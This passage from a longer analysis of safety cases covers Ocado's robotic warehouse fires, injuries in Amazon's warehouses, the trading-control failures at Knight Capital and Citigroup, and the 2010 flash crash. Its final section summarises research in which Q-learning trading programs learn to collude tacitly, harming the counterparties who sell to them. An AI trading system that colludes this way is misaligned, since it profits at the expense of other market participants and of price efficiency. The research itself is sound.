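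The authority also used the report to reaffirm its policy of promoting sprinklers, so it had some reason to stress the shut-off over any weakness in the sprinklers. It did not estimate what would have happened if the water had stayed on.

Andover had several nominally separate fire protections, but they depended on one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that smoke detection fails in one fire in 20 and sprinklers lose control of one fire in 20. If the failures were independent, both would fail in one fire in 400. But when detection fails, nobody calls the fire service and the sprinklers have to hold the fire for longer. If the sprinklers then fail half the time, both fail in one fire in 40.

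Ocado at first believed the fire was contained. The next day, in *Incident continued at Andover CFC* (2019), it announced that the fire had expanded overnight. Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked at the site over four days, using foam, hoses and ultra-high-pressure lances. Some residents had to leave their homes, and the building was a total loss.

In Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), the chief fire officer concluded that the firefighters could not have changed this outcome. The fire service was judging its own work and took the earlier delays as given, so the conclusion leaves open whether the building would still have burned down if the smoke detectors had worked.

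Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2020) put the cost of the Andover fire at £111.8 million, including the destroyed assets. Ocado also lost about a tenth of its sales capacity and planned to cut 400 jobs, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. Insurance eventually covered much of the financial damage. Ocado recognised £23.8 million of insurance income in 2019. Ocado Group reported another £99.9 million for 2020, and its *Final Results* (2022) reported £78.6 million for 2021. The total of about £202 million exceeds the initial cost because the insurance also paid for rebuilding and lost business.

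### Erith, 2021

After the Andover fire, Ocado removed the plastic lids, added smoke detectors close to the equipment and planned to install heat sensors. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the Erith grid and started another fire. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says the sprinklers came on and the fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid. About 800 staff left the building, and nobody was hurt.

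Ocado credited its fire protection measures, many of which it had introduced after a safety review in 2019. They probably helped, but the timing also differed. The Erith fire broke out around midday with hundreds of people in the building, while the Andover fire began in the middle of the night. One contained fire cannot show how well the measures would work with a slower response. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) also describes the Erith fire as deep-seated, with about 100 firefighters bringing it under control at 02:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours after the call.

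Erith sent out its first orders within a week, but Ocado did not expect full capacity to return until the end of November, partly because it had added temporary safety measures. Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) estimates that Ocado lost about 300,000 orders and £35 million in revenue to the disruption. After insurance, the net cost was around £10 million.

Removing the lids and replacing faulty chargers could not prevent a fire that began with a collision. Ocado did not explain in its statement why the robots collided. InternetRetailing's *Ocado reports sales growth as it expands its infrastructure* (2022) reports that the company upgraded to a new series of robots meant to prevent another fire for the same reasons. Fires could still start from causes that nobody has anticipated.

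A stronger safety case would therefore include a claim that a fire in any one robot will stay within a small area, however it starts. Engineers could test this by setting fire to a robot, with its battery, on a full-size section of loaded grid. They would need to repeat the test with the first detector disabled and with staff slow to respond, since both happened at Andover.

### What keeping people out does to a fire

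A grid does not need aisles because nobody has to walk between the bins. In a conventional warehouse, aisles can slow a fire by separating the racks, and they give firefighters a way in. The centre of an Andover grid was 40 metres from the nearest edge, through goods stacked 6 metres high. The fire authority described the seat of the fire as impossible to access. The building also had no high openings, because Ocado wanted to protect the groceries from outside influences, and this would have made it harder to let out heat and smoke.

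An empty grid also has fewer people to notice a problem, so the automatic detector has to pick up what a worker elsewhere might see or smell. At Andover, however, an engineer found the fire, after more than half an hour.

Ocado could give up some storage to give firefighters better access. A three-metre gap across a 120-metre grid would take up 2.5 per cent of its length. Robots would need a way over the gap, and only fire tests could show whether three metres was enough. Ocado would lose the use of that space every day, while much of the benefit would go to firefighters, neighbours and the insurer.

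Ocado's risk table shows how this hazard can be put in the wrong category. Ocado Group's *Annual Financial Report 2021* (2022) sets a "minimal" tolerance for risks to the safety of workers and customers, and a "flexible" one for business interruption, such as from fire. It also lists fire among the areas its safety audits cover, so it does not treat fire as purely a financial matter. But its description of the safety risk does not mention neighbours, and a fire on a grid with nobody inside can easily look like a threat to property alone.

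The same table also lists the "increasing proximity of human and robot operations" as an emerging threat to safety.

### Do robots make warehouse work safer?

Robots can remove some of the most dangerous work. If they move the goods, fewer people have to drive forklifts or walk near them. But someone often still has to take items out of the bins, and the robots can make that job more repetitive.

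Suppose, with invented figures, that a picker in a conventional warehouse takes 12 seconds to handle each item and 12 seconds to walk to the next. Over ten hours, the picker handles 1,500 items. If robots bring the bins to a fixed station and the walking disappears, the picker can handle 3,000. That means twice as many reaches with the same shoulder, without the rest that walking provided between items.

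This could make severe injuries rarer and strains more common. Suppose 100 workers in a conventional warehouse average one severe injury and five strains a year, while 100 in a robotic one average half a severe injury and eight strains. The robotic warehouse has half as many severe injuries but a total injury rate about 40 per cent higher. If each of its workers also ships twice as many parcels, it has about 30 per cent fewer injuries per parcel. A company could truthfully advertise the per-parcel figure, but the rates per worker matter more for someone deciding whether to take the job.

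The best-known dispute over injuries in robotic warehouses concerns Amazon, which uses robots in many of its warehouses. The Democratic majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee investigated the company for 18 months and published their findings in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024). They found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. In each of the previous seven years, its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers elsewhere in the industry.

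The two figures differ because the industry average includes Amazon. If Amazon accounted for 40 per cent of the industry's working hours and had 1.9 times the injury rate of other companies, its rate would be only about 40 per cent above the industry average. The comparison with other companies is more informative because it excludes Amazon from the baseline.

Amazon replied that it should be compared with other warehouse employers that have more than 1,000 workers, because its buildings in that category average 1,400. Adjusting for size is reasonable, but a few very large buildings can raise an average, and Amazon may itself make up much of the comparison group. The company also pointed out that its injury rate in courier and express delivery was about a third below the industry's, but that rate doesn't cover warehouse injuries.

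Amazon's figures over time are more relevant. From 2019 to 2023, its rate of recordable injuries, which need more than basic first aid, fell by 28 per cent in the United States. Its rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell by 75 per cent. If both figures are right, the share of recordable injuries that led to time off fell by about 65 per cent. Injuries may have become milder, but the share would also fall if Amazon gave more injured workers lighter duties instead of sending them home. The committee heard from workers who said the company had pressed them to return too soon.

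Nearly 500 workers told the committee about their experiences, and its staff interviewed 135 people. Amazon objected that this was a tiny fraction of its workforce. The main problem is that workers who have been hurt are more likely to come forward, so their accounts are better evidence of how injuries happen than of how often. The small fraction matters less, because even 135 people chosen at random would give a rough picture. The committee says it had to rely on workers' accounts because Amazon supplied only 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff.

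None of these overall rates can isolate the effect of robots, because they compare Amazon with other companies or with itself in earlier years, and Amazon also differs in its work targets, staff turnover and mix of goods. Even a comparison between Amazon's robotic and conventional sites could mislead if the robotic ones were newer or handled smaller items. A better study would follow the same sites before and after robots arrived, alongside similar sites that did not get them, and count severe injuries and strains separately.

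A recordable injury rate cannot show whether warehouse robots' stopping systems work, because it counts injuries the same way whatever their cause, whether a robot crushed a worker's foot or the worker strained a shoulder by reaching. By contrast, American regulators require driverless car companies to report individual crashes.

### A safe robot in an unsafe job

The committee says Amazon sets the number of tasks workers must complete each hour and limits the time they spend off task. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what each site's team is achieving, so it asks only for what "the vast majority" have shown to be doable.

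Workers' ability to meet a target is a poor test of whether the target is safe. Someone can meet it every week for months while a back injury develops. If struggling workers leave or move to other jobs, the average of those who remain will rise, and the target may rise with it.

According to the committee, Project Soteria, one of two internal Amazon projects that studied the problem, recommended changes to discipline for slow work and to time-off policies. Amazon's leaders rejected these changes and redirected the project from reducing injuries to maximising productivity without increasing injuries. The new objective treated the current injury level as a limit and did not require Amazon to reduce injuries, even if that level was already too high.

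Amazon says that its economists found Soteria's methods flawed and that the company never used the work. It also cites a case in Washington State, where a judge threw out citations against the company after six weeks of testimony, ruling that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling counts against the committee's view, but it does not show that the pace is safe.

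The second project, Elderwand, comes closer to a usable constraint. The committee says the project identified a maximum number of repetitions for preventing back injuries among pickers, that pickers regularly exceeded it, and that Amazon declined to impose it. Amazon says Elderwand tested forced breaks and found them ineffective. Both accounts could be true. Even if short breaks did not reduce injuries, the limit could still be right, and the result would be a reason to try another way of limiting repetitions.

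In a robotic warehouse, the software could enforce such a limit by waiting before it sends the next bin. The limit would be a real constraint only if managers could not lift it when orders piled up. If pickers handled 300 items an hour without the limit, a limit of 250 would require 20 per cent more picking hours to ship the same number of items.

Software can also reduce the strain of each movement. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to pick and stow more items between shoulder and mid-thigh height, and that this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5 per cent on average. But if that figure assumes a constant pace, working about 5 per cent faster would cancel the benefit.

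A robot's stopping system does not prevent strain injuries. The robot can stop for every person in its path and still deliver bins faster than the person at the station can safely empty them. The maker's safety case for the robot could be sound without mentioning the picking rate. The warehouse operator sets that rate, so its own safety case needs a claim about strain injuries, with evidence from workers' health over months as well as from stopping trials.

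Fines give operators little reason to accept a slower pace. The committee reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, can fine a company at most just over $16,000 for a serious violation. OSHA proposed less than $300,000 in penalties for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years, an average of under $6,000 per violation.

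## Knight Capital, Citigroup and the limits on automated orders

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its programs kept trading after filling customers' orders. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker typed a number into the wrong box, and the bank's software began executing a sale more than 3,000 times the intended size.

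Both firms had pre-trade controls to block bad orders before they reached the market, but the controls had gaps.

### How old code restarted at Knight

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

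Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Its order router, SMARS, split each "parent" order from a customer into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Engineers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if all eight servers had received the new code, but a technician missed one.

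Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on again, nothing in its code would stop it when the parent order was complete.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, much as Waymo gradually releases new software to its fleet. But the exchange's programme had not yet begun, so presumably no live order carried the flag and the gradual release could not expose the fault.

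From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

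| When | What went wrong | Missing control | What the control could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight retired Power Peg but left it on live servers | Deletion of unused code | Left the flag with nothing to activate |
| 2005 | Knight moved the share counter | A retest of the old code | Shown that Power Peg no longer stopped |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed one server | A check by a second technician | Found the server before the launch |
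| 1 August, from 8:01 | Staff did not act on 97 emails | A procedure for handling the emails | Given staff almost 90 minutes to fix the server |
| 9:30 | The router sent more orders than customers had asked for | A comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | Stopped each order once it was complete |
| Seconds later | An internal account passed its $2 million limit | A link between the limit and the router | Halted trading almost at once |
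| Until about 10:15 | Staff searched for the fault with the router connected | A rule on when to disconnect | Ended the trading within minutes |

The first four controls would have prevented this failure, and the last three would have limited the damage from almost any fault in the router, including unforeseen ones. Knight had already had a warning that it needed them. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used test data in the live market by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

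Automating the $2 million limit on the account that collected Knight's unwanted positions would have been especially effective. Those positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the limit would have taken effect almost immediately. Instead, it depended on someone watching a screen that did not show the limits or raise alerts, and that fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the positions building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where these came from because the account also held positions from other sources.

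Knight's router had one automatic control, which stopped it from buying at more than 9.5 per cent above the market price or selling at more than 9.5 per cent below it. The control did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of this kind. Even if it had covered them, it would probably have done little, because a program can lose a large amount of money by buying too many shares at ordinary prices.

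### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's controls blocked most of a trader's mistaken order but let through far more than the trader had intended to sell. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traces the order through the bank's systems. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but entered 58 million as the number of share index units, each worth nearly $7,700.

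| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | – | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Amount that hard limits stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Amount that the execution system rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| Amount that reached the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Amount that later controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
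| Actual sales before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Most trading systems have hard limits, which block an order and give the trader no way to override them, and soft limits, which produce a warning that the trader can dismiss. Only hard limits are constraints in the sense used for warehouse robots. Soft limits are useful for orders that are unusual but sometimes correct, provided the trader stops to think.

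The trader was unlikely to read every warning in Citigroup's pop-up box. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reports 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard limits. The box displayed 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss all the soft-limit warnings together without scrolling down. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders overrode these limits appropriately.

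Missing market data also undermined two of the checks. The trader looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value, but without a price the software had multiplied the 58 million units by minus one and displayed −58,000,000, close enough to the number the trader expected. The $100 million soft limit on the whole basket did trigger a warning, but only that the software could not find the basket's value. A safer design would have blocked any order whose value the software could not calculate.

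A final confirmation box did show the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

Simple arithmetic would have exposed a gap in Citigroup's hard limits. The bank capped each stock order at $2 billion but put no hard cap on the basket, so a basket of 349 stocks could reach $698 billion. The average order in the intended basket was worth about $166,000, so the cap was about 12,000 times what the trader needed. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, and the same limit in London would have stopped every order.

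The algorithm sold only $1.4 billion, partly because it was designed to spread the sales over the day in proportion to normal trading volume. The trader noticed an odd position after 11 minutes and cancelled the orders about three minutes later. During those minutes a broad index of European shares fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The trade cost Citigroup $48 million.

The team responsible for watching for such errors was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. A third monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that the bank's controls had suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

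Citigroup then added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets and cut the limit on each stock order to $250 million. It also reduced the price movement that would suspend trading in a stock from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, its level before March 2020. These changes would have prevented the same mistake. But a basket entered by accident as $1.4 billion, the amount Citigroup actually sold, would still pass the new basket limit. Preventing smaller errors therefore still depends partly on soft limits, which Citigroup could make more effective by requiring the trader to retype the total value or get a colleague's approval.

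### One order through three limits

Common pre-trade controls include price collars, which block orders priced too far from the market; value caps, which block orders that are too large; and message limits, which halt programs that send orders too quickly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a program has to buy 20,000 shares trading at $50. It may pay up to $50.50, and it divides the parent order into 200 child orders of 100 shares each, spread over ten minutes. The firm sets these limits:

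- The collar blocks any price more than 5 per cent from the market, so the program can pay at most $52.50.
- The cap blocks any parent order above $2 million. This one is worth at most 20,000 × $50.50 = $1.01 million.
- The message limit halts the program if it tries to send more than 60 child orders in a minute. It plans to send 20.

The order passes all three. The table shows what happens if something goes wrong.

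| Fault | What stops it | Shares bought |
|---|---|---|
| Someone types the top price as $55.50 | Price collar | 0 |
| Someone types 200,000 shares | Value cap | 0 |
| The program repeats child orders 600 times a second | Message limit | 6,000 |
| Someone types 30,000 shares | Nothing | 30,000 |
| The program repeats child orders 50 times a minute | Nothing | 225,000 after 45 minutes |

The last fault resembles Knight's but is slower. Each child order has a sensible price and size, and the program never sends them too fast. The firm can stop it by keeping a running total of the shares bought, which would halt the program after four minutes, when it reached the 20,000 shares the customer wanted. Knight's Power Peg code had lost this check in 2005.

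Tighter limits would catch more mistakes but also block more legitimate orders. If this firm's customers sometimes buy $1.9 million of shares, it cannot lower the cap to $1.2 million without blocking those purchases. It could instead set different caps for different customers.

The collar also depends on which market price the firm uses. If the firm measures 5 per cent from the latest price and the program's own buying pushes that price up to $52, the most the program can pay rises to $54.60. Measuring from the price when the order arrived avoids this, but also halts trading when the market moves for other reasons. Citigroup's control used the arrival price. The bank had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed the new threshold for two years.

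### Kill switches, and controls that are switched off

A kill switch cancels a firm's unfilled orders and stops new ones. It cannot undo completed trades, so its value depends on how quickly someone uses it.

In May 2021, a customer's order at Citigroup set off a loop that generated about 600 child orders a second. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, but Citigroup's technology team first sought the trading desk's approval and did not finish cancelling the order until 14:45. By then the program had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second, about 60 per cent of them came during that 18-minute delay.

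The bank had accidentally switched off its control against duplicate orders four months earlier. Staff had asked engineers to disable some checks that another system already performed, and a software bug disabled three others. Staff monitoring the algorithm received no warning because the disabled control would have sent it. Warehouse safety controllers test themselves often to find this kind of hidden fault. A trading firm could do the same by regularly sending a deliberately wrong order through its live controls, with a second barrier to keep it from reaching the exchange.

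### What the rules require

American brokers with direct market access must follow SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. In the European Union, firms that use trading algorithms must follow the RTS 6 technical standards. Britain kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, an article by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, summarises the main duties in the British version.

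| Subject | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade controls | Block orders that exceed capital or credit limits, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates | Have adequate controls before and after trades |
| Testing | No separate list of tests, but a general duty to manage risk | Test that algorithms work with each trading venue, and simulate extreme but plausible markets |
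| Emergency stop | Part of the general duty to manage risk | Keep a kill switch that can withdraw waiting orders immediately |
| Yearly review | Review whether the controls are effective; the chief executive certifies that they comply | Assess and validate the firm's own compliance; senior management reviews the result |

Both rules let each firm set its own limits, such as its price collar or value cap, much as Waymo sets its own safety targets. This makes sense because a cap that suits a pension fund's broker could be far too high for a small trading firm. But a firm can have every control the rules require and still set one too high to be useful, as Citigroup did with its $2 billion cap.

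Regulators usually judge the levels of these limits after an incident. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million, more than it had lost on the trade. This was also the Prudential Regulation Authority's first case under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

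### The 2025 review and the changes of 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which mainly trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents. It also requested data and held meetings.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server that every order had to pass through, which would have addressed one of Knight's main weaknesses. They also released new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades.

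The assessments were more uneven. Some omitted parts of RTS 6, such as the outsourcing of technology or the training of compliance staff. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover enough market conditions. At others, compliance staff did not understand the controls well enough to properly challenge the traders who relied on them.

The FCA did not name the firms or say how many had each weakness. It also did not report testing any controls itself, so its favourable view of them seems to rest mainly on what the firms supplied. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had required formal attestations from two of the ten firms and had sent no further data requests since the review.

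In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued non-binding guidance for the national regulators that supervise algorithmic trading. ESMA (2026) lists pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing as the areas where national practice had diverged. The guidance followed a 2024 investigation prompted by the 2022 "flash crash" in Nordic markets, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*. That crash coincided with Citigroup's sales.

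Many asset managers let software prepare a batch of orders and have a person release them with a click, and have treated this as ordinary rather than algorithmic trading. DAS INVESTMENT's *Algo-Trading* reports that ESMA now rejects this classification if the software sets the timing, price or size of the orders. Citigroup's trader approved $196 billion of sales with one click, so ESMA has good reason not to treat a click as proof that a person is in control.

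British changes in 2026 have been minor by comparison. The FCA has proposed removing short-selling flags from the records that firms keep under RTS 6, according to the National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*. The SEC does not appear to have changed Rule 15c3-5 this year.

### Is a yearly self-assessment a safety case?

Knight assessed its controls before the market access rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded that it complied. Its staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that said only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, because of a drafting error he did not notice.

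The SEC found that this was not enough, because the rule requires firms to review whether their controls are effective overall. As written, the American rule therefore requires something close to a safety argument. A firm can still produce a list instead, and a regulator may not notice until after an accident.

A list is also a poor way to find what is missing. In November 2020, Citigroup's auditors tested 31 controls in the business that later made the $444 billion error and rated 61 per cent of them effective. Even a rating of 100 per cent would not have shown that the bank needed a hard limit on baskets, because auditors cannot test a control that does not exist. The percentage also gives a minor control as much weight as a vital one.

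Citigroup's self-assessment of March 2021 was more critical. The Prudential Regulation Authority had asked firms to check for 11 common weaknesses in their trading controls, and Citigroup found shortcomings in all 11 areas and planned 59 improvements. The $444 billion error happened 13 months later. Citigroup was making progress on the improvements, but a list of tasks does not show which gap could do the most damage or whether the firm should restrict trading until that gap is closed.

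A safety case would start from the harm. Citigroup could have claimed, for example, that no single typing mistake could make the London desk sell more than $200 million of shares. To support this claim, it would have had to consider a wrong price, a wrong quantity and a failed data feed, and name the control that stopped each one. Simple multiplication would have disproved the claim, because 349 orders of $2 billion each total $698 billion.

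The bank would also have needed to send wrong orders through a copy of the whole chain of systems. It had tested each system separately, so its tests could not show what would happen to an oversized basket between the trader's screen and the exchange.

RTS 6 does not prevent a firm from writing its self-assessment this way, and the simulations it requires would provide some of the evidence. The FCA found that outside auditors often improved the assessments by recommending specific changes. But a firm that works through the standards one article at a time will naturally produce a list. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* also reports that ESMA encourages firms to develop internal checklists from its guidance.

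Even a good safety case for the firm's own losses would not cover the risk to other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors traded at the wrong price. A limit based on how much the firm can afford to lose may be much too high to protect them. Programs can also disrupt a market while each stays within its own limits, as they did in the crash of May 2010.

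## Trading programs that harm the market within their limits

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when American share prices were already falling, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program followed its instructions and sold them all in about 20 minutes. In that time the market fell by more than 5 per cent and then mostly recovered. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

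The contracts, called E-minis, follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors can sell them to protect themselves against a fall in share prices. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated the crash with the SEC. Their staff's report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), does not name the seller, but according to CNNMoney (2010) it was widely reported to be the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The company said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

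### A rule that fed on volume

The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This kind of target normally keeps a large order small compared with the market. But it works only if high volume means there are plenty of buyers, which was not true that afternoon.

1. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300.
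2. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding, so they were now competing with the program for buyers.
3. They also traded heavily with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holding.
4. All this trading counted as volume, and the program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

The strength of this loop depends on how often traders resell what the program sells. Suppose, with invented figures, that unrelated trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute and that traders pass on each of the program's contracts k times. If the program's sales settle at a steady rate, s, that rate is:

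s = 900 / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k))

If traders don't resell the contracts they buy from the program, it sells about 990 a minute. If they resell each contract five times, it sells about 1,960 a minute, and if they resell each one nine times, it sells 9,000. Once resales reach slightly more than ten per contract, the program's sales have no steady rate and keep growing until the order is complete or something else stops them.

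Citigroup's algorithm in 2022 followed normal trading volume, so a burst of trading should not have sped it up as it did Waddell & Reed's program. Waddell & Reed's program could also have had a price limit. The firm had previously taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using both manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time.

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange, CME, automatically paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

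Individual shares were still in trouble. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused trading when prices moved too far, so staff could check what was happening. Some firms then withdrew from the market altogether. In some shares, the only remaining offers to buy were stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a penny that nobody expected to trade at. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

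Sending no orders is a reasonable safe state for one firm, but on 6 May so many firms stopped sending orders at the same time that other investors had almost nobody to trade with.

### How much the order mattered

The order was large for one trader but made up only about 1.5 per cent of the E-minis traded that day. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate that an order of this size would normally lower the price by 0.61 per cent, but the price fell by 5.12 per cent. They suggest that speed may explain the difference, because the program sold about 15 times faster than was usual for such orders. If the effect grows in proportion to speed, the predicted fall is about 9 per cent, which is more than the actual fall. The estimate is too rough to show that speed was the cause, but it is enough to answer the objection that the order was too small to cause such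 a fall.

Other sellers mattered too. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while all long-term sellers together had sold a net total of more than 80,000. The program then sold its remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, at more than twice its earlier average rate, while prices were rising, so its selling did not push prices down under all conditions. Kyle and Obizhaeva's explanation is that traders can take very fast selling as a sign of bad news and return to the market when no news arrives.

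Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices aligned across markets by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Their paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offers "suggestive evidence" that this trading broke down, which would have left the seller dependent on buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

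Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini records to the millisecond and found them consistent with the regulators' account. They doubt the American government's later claim that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others. They also found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later as prices fell. The recovery began just after the reports became late enough for the system to label them as delayed. The late data may have driven buyers away, and the labels, rather than the five-second pause, may have brought them back. The researchers call this finding preliminary.

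Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders kept to the same pattern of buying and selling as on the three previous days, so the crash did not require them to behave unusually. High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The study is not fully independent of the official account, which drew on an early version of it.

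### Programs that learn to hold back

The seller's staff chose the 9 per cent rule in 2010, but newer programs can learn their own rules from the profits they make. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated several such programs in one market and found that they earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating or being instructed to cooperate.

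The market is an extended version of economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which an informed trader knows something about what an asset is worth, other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of their orders. A large order from the informed trader moves the price and reveals some of what the trader knows. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the new version as an infinitely repeated game between learning programs.

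Dou and colleagues give each program the same kind of objective:

V(s) = max over x of { E[u | s, x] + ρ × E[V(s′) | s, x] }

Here s is the current situation, x is the order, u is the immediate profit, and s′ is the situation that follows. V is the value of being in a situation, and ρ, a number below one, sets how much future profit counts. The programs have no model of how the market works, so they use Q-learning. Each program keeps an estimate of how good every order size is in every situation. It usually chooses the order with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and adjusts the estimate based on the resulting profit. The objective has no term for the other programs.

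A simplified example shows why traders can profit by holding back. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy in total.

| Behaviour | A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
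| Only B holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

When both hold back, each earns $2,000 more. The people who sell to them get a worse price, and the market price reflects only half of the $12 instead of two-thirds. But each trader could increase its profit further by buying more while the other holds back, so something has to deter both from doing that.

One of the two mechanisms Dou and colleagues identify is a price trigger. The traders cannot see each other's orders, but an unusually large price rise suggests that somebody has bought too much, and the programs learn to respond by trading aggressively for a while. In the example, A gains $2,250 once by buying more, then loses $2,000 in each round of competition. Two such rounds outweigh the gain, provided future profits count nearly as much as present ones. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026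 survey, explains that this mechanism arises only when price efficiency and the traders' information advantage are not too high.

The other mechanism, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", does not depend on threats. Large orders lose more money when other investors' trades happen to move the price the wrong way. After a few such losses, a program may underestimate the value of large orders and stop placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct its estimate. If every program learns in the same way, they all place orders that are too small, and each profits because the others do the same. This can happen even in an efficient market. A regulator that stopped programs from punishing one another would therefore remove only one of the two causes.

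### From simulations to real markets

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the former fund manager Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection bears on whether anyone has broken the law, but the sellers in the example lose the same amount whether or not the behavior counts as collusion.

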